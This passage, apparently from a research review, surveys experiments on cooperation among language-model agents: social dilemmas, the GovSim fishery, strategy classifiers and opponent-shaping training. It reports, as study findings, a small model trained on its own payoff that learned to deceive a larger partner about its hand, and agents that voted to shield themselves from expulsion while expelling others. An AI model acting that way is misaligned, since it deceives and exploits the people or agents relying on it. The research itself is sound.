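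A current model would probably write better scenarios than GPT-3 did. The checkers' failure is more worrying, because they were paid people who got regular feedback on their mistakes. Their failure also matters for training, because a model trained on mislabelled Stag Hunts might cooperate in every example without ever facing the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner.

Automatic filters are cheaper but can discard good examples. Chan and colleagues trained a classifier on dictator-game scenarios and tested it on 60 of them. At a strict setting, it accepted 13, all correctly, but rejected half of the good ones. That loss may be acceptable for training data, since the trainer can always generate more.

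Data from numerical games can be misread too. In Huynh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two players who choose Option A get 6 each and two who choose Option B get 2 each. If they differ, the one who chose B gets 10 and the other gets 0. B is defection if these numbers are points to win, but A is defection if they are penalties. The paper describes the numbers in the order that suits points, but it labels A as defection and reports its results as penalties, so only the penalty reading fits the labels. Anyone who reused the logs with the wrong reading would mislabel every cooperator as a defector. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the numbers in the same way when playing in Vietnamese for very small stakes, where it seemed to be maximising its penalties.

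Models' training text also includes a great deal about these games. When Chan and colleagues told the largest GPT-3 model to answer as a game theorist, it cooperated much less in the prisoner's dilemma, so it had evidently learned some version of the textbook answer. A log of such a model's play may reflect what it learned about the game and give little evidence of how it would treat a partner elsewhere. Binz and colleagues checked Psych-101 for memorised text by measuring how quickly each prompt became predictable as the model processed it, and found no sign of it. That test can detect a memorised passage, but it can't show that a game is new to a model, because the model may recognise a familiar dilemma described in new words.

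Renaming the moves helps a little. Huynh and colleagues used "Option A" and "Option B" so that the word "cooperate" wouldn't give the answer away. But A was always defection, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look selfish. A model trained on these logs could also learn to write "B" without learning anything about cooperation. Swapping the labels at random from game to game solves both problems, though the payoffs may still reveal which move is cooperative.

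### Recognising a strategy from the moves

To keep only reciprocal players, for example, a trainer has to work out which strategy each player was following. Huynh and colleagues automated this step by training several classifiers to identify strategies. They generated artificial games from four known strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In some of the games, they flipped 5% of the moves at random. The best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, correctly identified the strategy in about 94% of the noisy games.

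They applied it to logs from real language models and used its result only when it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. By this measure, GPT-4o followed a strategy of always defecting in about 10% of cases, and Mistral Large did so in about 20%.

The 94% figure comes from games in which every player followed one of the four strategies, but a language model may follow none of them. Grim isn't one of the four, although 21% of human players followed it in one experiment described in the previous section, so the classifier would have to mislabel a Grim player.

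Short or peaceful games also make it hard to identify a player's strategy. As with human players, unbroken cooperation doesn't show who would have retaliated. Huynh and colleagues added every strategy that fits the moves, which avoids guessing but doesn't settle which one the player was using. A better remedy is to choose the partner's moves, for example by having the partner defect in round 1, cooperate in round 2 and defect in round 3.

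| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Grim | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Four rounds are enough to tell these strategies apart if no player makes a mistake, but a thousand rounds of self-play between two cooperative models might not be enough.

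### Can models stand in for human players?

Collecting records from human volunteers is slow and expensive, so a model that could produce human-like records on demand would be useful. The best evidence that this could work comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), in which three open models played the same 121 single-round games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. People cooperated 48% of the time on average and Llama-3.1-8B 40%, and Llama's pattern across the games closely resembled the human one. Qwen's choices stayed near those that game theory prescribes, and Mistral cooperated far more often than people did, at 72%.

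When the researchers asked Llama for an answer without reasoning, its cooperation looked almost random. It matched the human pattern only after they guided it through the reasoning step by step and used a second model to discard illogical replies. Because they tried three models and four ways of asking, a good match to known human data is weaker evidence than a correct prediction. Cera Palatsi and colleagues did register predictions for games that people haven't yet played, which would be a fairer test.

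The match is also between averages, so a model can reproduce the overall rate of cooperation in each game without behaving like any particular type of player. The original experimenters had sorted the human players into types, such as the 30% who cared most about not falling behind their opponent and the 17% who always cooperated.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much less encouraging result for repeated games. They compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers people approve of. They tested how well the probabilities each model gave to the possible moves tracked 10,050 decisions by real people in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated two-player games. The base model did better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons.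 In the repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the base model did better in 81 comparisons and the aligned model in 13.

Aligned models did better when there was no history to consider. They won 57 comparisons to 14 on a set of 2,416 single-round games, and led in the opening round of three of the longer games. This table gives the number of comparisons each kind of model won.

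| Game | Round 1: aligned | Round 1: base | Later rounds: aligned | Later rounds: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 61 | 32 | 4 | 82 |
| Negotiation | 39 | 33 | 1 | 56 |
| Persuasion | 30 | 23 | 8 | 31 |

Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training steers models towards behaviour that people endorse, and away from the bluffing and retaliation people actually engage in. Telling the models to act selfishly didn't close the gap. The counts make the result look more decisive than it is. They don't reflect the size of each win, which was fairly small in the repeated two-player games, and 97 of the 235 comparisons involved one model family, Qwen. The people were also playing against language models, usually without knowing it.

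The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used aligned models in single-round games, where Shapira and colleagues also found that aligned models do well. Ou and colleagues found a similar pattern when chatbots from 2023 and early 2024 played the trust game. The chatbots' first transfers in single-round games resembled those of humans, but their repayments and their play over several rounds differed more. Trust and reciprocity develop over several rounds, so trainers most need the models for these longer games, where they are least reliable.

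The problem extends beyond games. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that assistant training made models worse at predicting people in every kind of experiment in Psych-201. The average effect was small, but in the Qwen family it grew with each generation. Centaur was an exception, because further training on human choices had improved its predictions even on tasks it hadn't trained on. Whether further training makes a model less human-like therefore depends on what the training rewards.

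Model-generated play can still supplement human records. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2024), an earlier paper from Shapira's group, showed that a predictor trained only on games between language models could forecast human choices in a repeated persuasion game. With enough of these games, the predictor could beat one trained on human data, but a mixture of the two kinds of data gave the best predictions. This evidence comes from one kind of game and may not extend to others. In *GLEE* (2024), the source of most of Shapira and colleagues' records, people earned much more than the models in persuasion but less than all of them in negotiation.

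Using an aligned model as the partner may be the greater danger for someone training a cooperative model. In the worked game, the investor cut its transfer from 8 to 2 after the betrayal. A more forgiving model in the investor's place might have sent 8 again, and the trustee could have kept another 24. Shapira and colleagues measured how well models predict people, not how the models themselves play, so this is a risk to test for. If the risk is real, a trustee trained against such partners would learn that betrayal doesn't reduce later transfers, and would then meet people who retaliate.

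## What do groups of AI agents do with a shared resource?

Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can fish indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty by the end of the third month.

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | Fish after regrowth |
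|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The greedier group catches 160 tons in all, against 600 over twelve months of restraint. (The restrained group could reach 650 by emptying the lake in the twelfth month, if it knew there would be no thirteenth.)

Like the five boats in the first section, each agent still has a reason to overfish. An agent that takes 2 extra tons now loses only 0.8 of a ton next month, because all five share the loss.

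An agent might take 12 tons for three reasons. It may have miscalculated and expect the lake to survive a catch of 60 tons a month. It may know the limit and take the extra fish anyway. Or it may be willing to stop at 10 but expect the others to take 20, so that holding back would only leave more for them. The record of the game shows the same 12 tons in each case, but different training data would help. A model that can't work out the limit needs practice at arithmetic rather than examples of generous fishermen, but that practice won't restrain a model that already knows the limit.

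Researchers studied shared resources with simpler learning agents before language models could play such games. In the commons-harvest games that Pérolat and colleagues used in 2017, agents gather apples in a small simulated world, and apples regrow only where others remain nearby. Leibo and colleagues included similar games in Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of agents published in 2021. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that this research studied behaviour learned through reinforcement. Those agents had to discover by trial and error that overharvesting stops apples from regrowing, whereas a language model can read the rules and, in principle, work out the limit before it takes anything.

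### GovSim and its 2024 scores

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, turned the fishery above into GovSim, a test for language models. Five copies of the same model play the fishermen. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all the decisions at once. It then makes each agent's catch public, and the agents discuss whatever they like. They use their memories of earlier months in the next decision. The remaining fish double, up to 100, but if the stock ever falls below 5, nobody can fish again. The game lasts at most twelve months.

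Two other versions use the same arithmetic in different stories, one about sheep on a pasture and the other about factories that pollute a river. The instructions explain the rules but are meant to avoid nudging the agents towards cooperation or greed.

The main score is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Five agents who each caught only one ton a month would score perfectly but leave most of the sustainable catch in the lake. Piatti and colleagues therefore also recorded how much each agent harvested, how equal the harvests were and how often agents took more than was sustainable. If all the agents harvest exactly the sustainable limit every month, each gets 120 units over the year.

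The table shows some of the 2024 results, averaged over five runs of each version. The models are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Units harvested per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
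| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

Eight of the 13 models in the paper's main table never kept a resource going for the full year. Llama-3-70B's 20 units per agent add up to the whole initial stock, so its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Three other models did the same.

Even the best groups did worse when a selfish agent joined. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a routine, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

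### How newer models do

Newer models seem to manage an easy fishery much better, although nobody has run exactly the same test on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery similar to GovSim's, with five agents and the same rate of regrowth. In 72.5% of the 40 ordinary runs, the stock lasted twelve rounds with at least one agent still fishing. The 13 models in GovSim's main table had an average survival rate of about 13%.

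Part of that gap comes from differences between the tests. Rehm used only the fishery, the easiest of GovSim's three versions. His agents also had to eat 7 units a round, and any agent that ran out of food and savings left the game for good, which reduced the pressure on the lake. The figure is 52.5% if we count only the runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving.

Changing only the payoffs can make a model look much more cooperative. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of four equal GPT-4o agents sustained a shared pool in all five runs, compared with 53% of runs in GovSim. GovSim used the same model, but Borah's agents earned points for what they left in the pool as well as for what they took.

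Agents running on a recent model can still do badly when they can't talk to each other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim this way with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the fishery lasted 47% of the twelve rounds on average, the pasture 21%, and the river 12%, which is less than two rounds.

Most of the 2026 experiments used the smaller and cheaper versions of current models, so the strongest ones may do better.

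### Failing to work out the limit

Piatti and colleagues blamed the collapses mainly on poor foresight. They gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills, such as predicting how the stock would change and calculating the sustainable catch. Choosing a sustainable harvest when asked in isolation correlated most closely with survival (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). No model did this more than 30% of the time.

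These correlations fit the explanation but don't establish it. More capable models tend to be better at arithmetic, planning and negotiation, so comparing models can't show which of these skills preserved the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested whether agents would stop overfishing if given some help from universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that means asking "what if everybody did that?" before acting. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying, roughly, that the lake would be emptied if all five agents caught as much as they could. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units.

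However, the sentence that raised the moral question also included a number, and stated that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than that. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which repeats the experiment, gives the same wording. Agents that couldn't calculate the limit no longer had to. The improvement is therefore good evidence that many models lacked the number, but weak evidence that they lacked the moral principle. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some groups only the question and others only the number.

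More reasoning should fix the problem if miscalculation is its only cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this with four agents that shared an energy reserve. Each agent ran a household that produced solar power by day and needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night. After using their stored energy, the four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and barely refilled when nearly empty. The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce what the whole group could draw later. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

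The researchers changed only how quickly the reserve refilled. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 almost always kept it healthy when it could regain at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but effectively drained it in 29 of 30 runs when it could regain only 9.17. The shortfall was less than half a kilowatt-hour per household per night, which the agents could have covered by switching off a few appliances or sharing more of their daytime surplus.

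More reasoning helped only one of the three models. With Gemini, the reserve averaged 46% below the level at which it refills fastest, and higher reasoning effort reduced that shortfall to 10%. GPT's shortfall went from 39% to 46%, which is within chance variation, and Grok's stayed at about 58%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how purely self-interested households would behave if they could plan ahead. Households that valued each round at 95% of the one before would preserve the reserve, but those that valued it at 90% would drain it if it refilled slowly. The models' results were close to those of the less patient households. Selfishness alone therefore needn't empty a shared reserve, because a selfish agent that plans far enough ahead will save electricity for its own later use. The researchers acknowledge that planning poorly, misunderstanding how the reserve refills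 or failing to coordinate could each have produced the same decline.

Where miscalculation is the cause, the training data doesn't need to involve other players. A program can check the answer to a question such as "how much can five agents take from a stock of 80 without shrinking it?" (8 each), and a trainer can generate thousands of similar questions.

### Knowing the limit and taking more

A researcher can test whether a model takes too much on purpose by keeping the regrowth rule fixed and changing what the model can do without consequences. Borah did this with four agents and a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, and every agent also earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. An agent that leaves $3 therefore gives up 1 point, while all four agents, including itself, earn 0.75 each. This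 makes each round a public goods game in which the remaining pool carries over to the next round.

In the basic game, all four agents choose at the same time, and none can take more than $30. In the second version, one agent is a boss, who chooses last after seeing what the others took. In the third, the last mover is a king and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king can also announce the size of the pool at the start of the round, and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds, with five runs per cell.

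| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 kept the pool going in all ten runs without a king. The pool grows back the same way when there is a king, so the king's power to take everything is a much likelier explanation for the five collapses than difficulty with the arithmetic.

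However, the GPT-5 king served its own interests poorly. The four agents together earned an average of 185 points under a king and 925, or about 231 each, as equals. Even if the king had taken all 185 points, it would have earned less than the average member of the equal group. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. A patient, selfish king would play the same way, and this does no harm until the game is over.

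Reasoning can also lead a model to take more when there is no future stock to protect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment as a test of how agents behave when they can punish one another. Among people, punishment brought contributions close to the maximum, as the second section described. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the models' free-riding as evidence that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

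This fits with the finding that models that were better at calculation did better in GovSim. An agent that reasons carefully about a fishery will see that emptying the lake hurts everyone, including itself. But in a single round of a public goods game, the same reasoning will lead it to keep its money, because that always earns it more. Training a model to reason better could therefore improve how it manages a fishery while reducing what it contributes to a public good.

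Rehm's experiment shows more directly what agents know, because the agents wrote down their remedies. After each harvest, an agent could propose a law as a short computer program. The software tested the law and showed the agents a preview of its effects before they voted. A law that won a majority stayed in force. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

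When fish were plentiful, lawmaking seemed to help. The share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. The difference was significant when tested alone (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.21), so the experiment needs repeating.

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough to feed four agents at 7 units each but not five. At least one agent starved in every group without laws and in 97.5% of groups with laws. Across all the versions, the agents made 2,171 proposals, and about 17% of these would have reduced demand on the lake by expelling someone named in the preview. The agents passed only 1.6% of those, compared with 35% of the proposals to cap catches.

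Agents protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, approved its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel another agent and 3% of the time when they would expel itself. But selfishness is too simple an explanation for refusing to expel a neighbour, which can also be decent. When Rehm gave the group a shared treasury of 100 units, 27.5% of groups avoided starvation, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by redistributing the money. When the models were allowed to reason at length, the success rate was the same, but every successful group removed members.

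The votes also depended heavily on presentation. Rehm tested two versions of one law that differed only in when they expelled someone. The version that did so immediately, so that the preview named the victim, passed 8% of the time, while the version that waited until a later round passed 55% of the time. Adding a single sentence could raise an agent's approval of its own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A trainer who wanted to label these votes as cooperative or selfish would first have to decide whether voting to exile a neighbour counts as cooperation, and would then have to account for the same model voting both ways on nearly the same law.

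### Failing to coordinate

An agent may know the limit and be willing to respect it, yet still overfish because it doubts that the others will hold back. People abandon a stag hunt for the same reason, and talking is the obvious remedy.

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived most often. Without it, the agents overused the resource by about 22% more. In the runs with discussion, negotiation made up more than half of the statements, and in most conversations the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had found that discussion had a similar benefit among people, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

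Discussion also spreads information. If one agent works out that the limit is 10 and tells the others, four agents who couldn't calculate it will fish sustainably. Removing discussion takes away both the promises and this information, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from coordination.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether agents could coordinate without talking, changing only how they were told to reason. One prompt asked each agent to predict what the others would do and then choose its best response. Another, which they call "theory of scene", asked each agent to consider whether the others depend on the same resource and whether what one takes is lost to the rest, and then to work out a division that every agent would arrive at. The table shows averages over the three GovSim versions, with 50 games of each.

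| Reasoning prompt | Share of the twelve rounds survived | Total harvest (about 600 is the sustainable maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 27% | 155 |
| Predict the others, then respond | 32% | 207 |
| Theory of scene | 85% | 400 |

Predicting the other agents' actions helped very little. According to Yuan and colleagues, an agent that expects the others to harvest sees a reason to harvest first. Since all five agents are copies, they all reach the same conclusion and make the prediction come true by acting on it.

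Survival rose from 32% to 85% when only the prompt changed, with the same model and rules. Unlike the universalization sentence, the new prompt didn't include a calculated limit, so the model must have been able to fish sustainably all along. This suggests that its expectations about the others were a large part of the problem. But the test doesn't isolate those expectations, because asking agents to divide a contested resource also hints that they ought to share it. When Yuan and colleagues dropped the step about whether the agents were drawing on the same resource, survival fell to 58%. The agents then tended to divide up the whole stock instead of the part that would grow back, so they were sharing but had the limit wrong.

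Telling agents how they relate to each other can change how well they manage a shared resource. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told groups of three GovSim agents that their relations were friendly or hostile. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The friendly groups clearly managed the resource better than the hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with instructions that didn't mention relations, friendly wording improved some models' results and worsened others'. A trainer who finds that a model manages the resource well among "friends" should also check how it behaves among strangers.

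Electing a leader is another way to get a group to agree on one plan. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added an election to each GovSim round. The candidates, whose personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive, each proposed a harvest policy. All the agents received the winner's policy, but each still chose its own catch. Only the leader saw the true harvest figures, and it reported them to the group. In some runs, the agents were allowed to lie.

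Elected leadership raised the group's total welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. This fishery was harder to sustain than the original because the remaining stock was multiplied each month by a random number between 1 and 3. A stock of 50 tons might not grow at all, and on average would return to only 87.5 tons, so catching 50 tons every month was no longer safe.

The agents most often elected candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having such a leader, and some from having a single policy that everyone has read. The leader couldn't force anyone to comply, so the improvement depended on agents choosing to follow the policy.

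Training for coordination requires records of whole groups, including what the agents said to each other and whether they kept their word. Records of only the agents' catches would leave out the agreement that made it safe for them to take less.

### Groups of hundreds

Five agents can discuss a limit and notice who breaks it, but several hundred can't easily do either. Running that many language models for every round would also be expensive, so Willis and colleagues asked each model to write a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. The programs could play thousands of games without calling the model again. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game when told to look after the group, and another 512 when told to look after themselves.

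The programs played three games of 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. They could not communicate and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. One game was a public goods game, and another involved a shared resource that regrows. The third was a collective risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes, but further contributions are wasted.

For players who care about the group, the collective risk game is almost purely a coordination problem, because some players have to contribute while others refrain. Groups made up entirely of public-spirited programs contributed too much. Welfare was highest when about half of the programs were selfish, because the selfish ones held back and unintentionally kept the group from contributing too much.

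Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant and tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Public-spirited users in groups of 4 | Public-spirited users in groups of 64 |
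|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In small groups, public-spirited assistants sometimes end up together by chance and do so well that other users copy them. This rarely happens in a group of 64.

Players in the larger groups also had a stronger temptation to act selfishly. In the public goods game, the multiplier was 2 for every group size, so a player who contributed one unit got back 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the shared-resource game, when the resource is fully stocked, one greedy player reduces the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of 4 but by less than 1% in a group of 64. A selfish player in the larger group therefore has much less reason to worry about its effect on later rounds. The results reflect both the difficulty of coordinating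 many players and the change in each player's incentives, and the exact figures also depend on how readily users copy each other.

Groups can also do poorly without selfish instructions. Gemini's programs managed the shared resource well in groups of 4, whatever the mix of selfish and public-spirited ones. In groups of 64, they reached only about half of the possible welfare, even when every program had instructions to look after the group. Claude's and GPT's public-spirited programs did well at every size. Testing Gemini's strategies only in groups as small as GovSim's would not have revealed the problem.

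## What does a model learn when it is rewarded with its own payoff?

In most experiments, two models that are each rewarded with their own total payoff over many rounds learn to defect against each other. This happens even though, as the first section showed, a selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate in a long game.

### Why selfish learners drift to defection

Reinforcement learning works best when a model's environment stays the same while it learns. If both players in a game are learning, each one's partner changes after every update. Ordinary training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment and optimizes the player's replies to how that partner plays now. Researchers call a player trained this way a naive learner.

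A naive learner can still learn from retaliation. If its partner always played tit-for-tat, the learner would get a lower payoff in the round after each defection, and it would learn to cooperate. But early in training, the partner seldom reciprocates reliably enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, calculate how much a partner must reciprocate for cooperation to increase a player's own payoff. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. They measure the partner's reciprocity, *r*, as its chance of cooperating after the player cooperates minus its chance of cooperating after the player defects. Over a long game, each extra act of cooperation loses the player *c* and brings back *br* on average, so the player gains from cooperating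 only if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5, so training favours cooperation only if *r* exceeds one third. Suppose the partner cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and 40% of the time after defection. Its reciprocity, *r*, is then 0.2, so the learner gives up 0.5 with each extra cooperative move and gets back only 0.3, and training makes it cooperate less. If the partner instead cooperated 90% of the time after cooperation, *r* would be 0.5, the learner would get back 0.75, and training would make it cooperate more.

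A small network starts by playing more or less at random, so *r* is close to zero for both players. Training then makes each player less likely to cooperate, whatever the other did, until neither reciprocates at all.

Selfish learners can also end up cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of them who all played each other, with *b* twice as large as *c*. When they all learned at the same speed, they all ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat, which almost always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, the players first stopped forgiving defections. But when speeds varied, the slow learners were still answering cooperation with cooperation at that point, which made it profitable for the others to cooperate too. These simulated players are far simpler than a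 language model, since each one's strategy consists of just two probabilities.

### Learning to influence the partner

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sandholm and Crites showed in 1996 that two simple learning programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma settle on mutual defection. It also mentions an exception from 2023, in which Bertrand and colleagues got such programs to find win-stay-lose-shift by starting them with optimistic payoff estimates and having them play against themselves.

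Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed what the learner takes into account. Their method, LOLA, was the first widely used form of opponent shaping. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings that determine how the two players behave, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its own payoff,

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂).

A LOLA player instead tries to increase

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

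where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner will make in its next update if it is a naive learner. That change depends on θ₁. If player 1 repays cooperation and punishes defection, cooperating becomes more profitable for player 2, and its next update makes it more cooperative. LOLA therefore gives player 1 a selfish reason to reciprocate before its partner does.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The table shows the average payoff per round to the player named in each row.

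| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Two naive learners almost always defect, while two LOLA players cooperate nearly all the time, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a naive learner plays against a LOLA player, both do better than a pair of naive learners, but the LOLA player gains more.

LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA players picked up were their own colour.

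That result required each player to have access to the other's internal settings. When the players had to estimate these from each other's moves, the figure fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this as a kind of arrogance, since each player expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA is also hard to apply to language models, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of settings, and these models have billions.

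### Language models in three games

Unlike an agent that starts with random moves, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and trained to be helpful, so one might expect it to avoid the drift to defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three two-player games of ten rounds each.

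The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The instructions label the moves A and B and don't name the game.

In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. Each player asks for a number of hats, books and balls. If the requests for one kind of item add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the requests. Together, the players do best if each item goes to whoever values it more, but each is tempted to ask for everything.

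The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values them at 1. Neither knows who has won until they exchange one message each, in which they may lie. Both then request coins at the same time, and if the requests total more than ten, the game again divides the coins in proportion to them. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round.

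If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which gives the winner 50 points and the loser 5. If the loser asks for nothing, the winner gets 100, so the loser gives up 5 points and the winner gains 50. Each player wins about half of the hands, so two players who always make this sacrifice average 50 points a round, while two who always ask for all ten coins average 27.5. As in the trust game, the player who makes the sacrifice relies on the other to do the same later.

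Luck makes these games hard to learn from. A player with the winning hand may earn 100 points and a player with the losing hand can't earn more than 10, however well either plays. Piche and colleagues therefore ran groups of games with the same sequence of hands and compared each game only with the others in its group. Suppose a player earns 300, 260, 240 and 220 points in four such games. The other three games average 240, so the first gets a score of +60, and training makes the player's choices in it more likely. They repeated this calculation for every round, counting only the payoffs from that round onwards. Their approach adapts GRPO, a common training method that compares a model's different answers to the same prompt.

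They then trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on their own payoffs in self-play. All became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out more cooperative than a greedy player but lost that extra cooperation with training. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. Prior training on human text and human approval therefore didn't keep these models from the old problem of learning to play greedily, though all of them were small.

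In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. Lying would have gained them little, since the other player would ask for everything anyway. They behaved differently when their partner was easier to fool.

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. When it had scissors, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one example from the paper, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic without considering whether its partner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps.

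Both exploited models were using low reasoning effort and might have caught the lie with more thinking. But the small model lied without being told to, when it was rewarded for its own points and had a partner that believed it.

### What Advantage Alignment adds

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to get agents to cooperate without making them easy to exploit. Duque and colleagues had developed this less compute-intensive form of opponent shaping for small networks. It assumes that the partner is learning to increase its own total payoff, and that the partner more often chooses moves that it predicts will have high payoffs.

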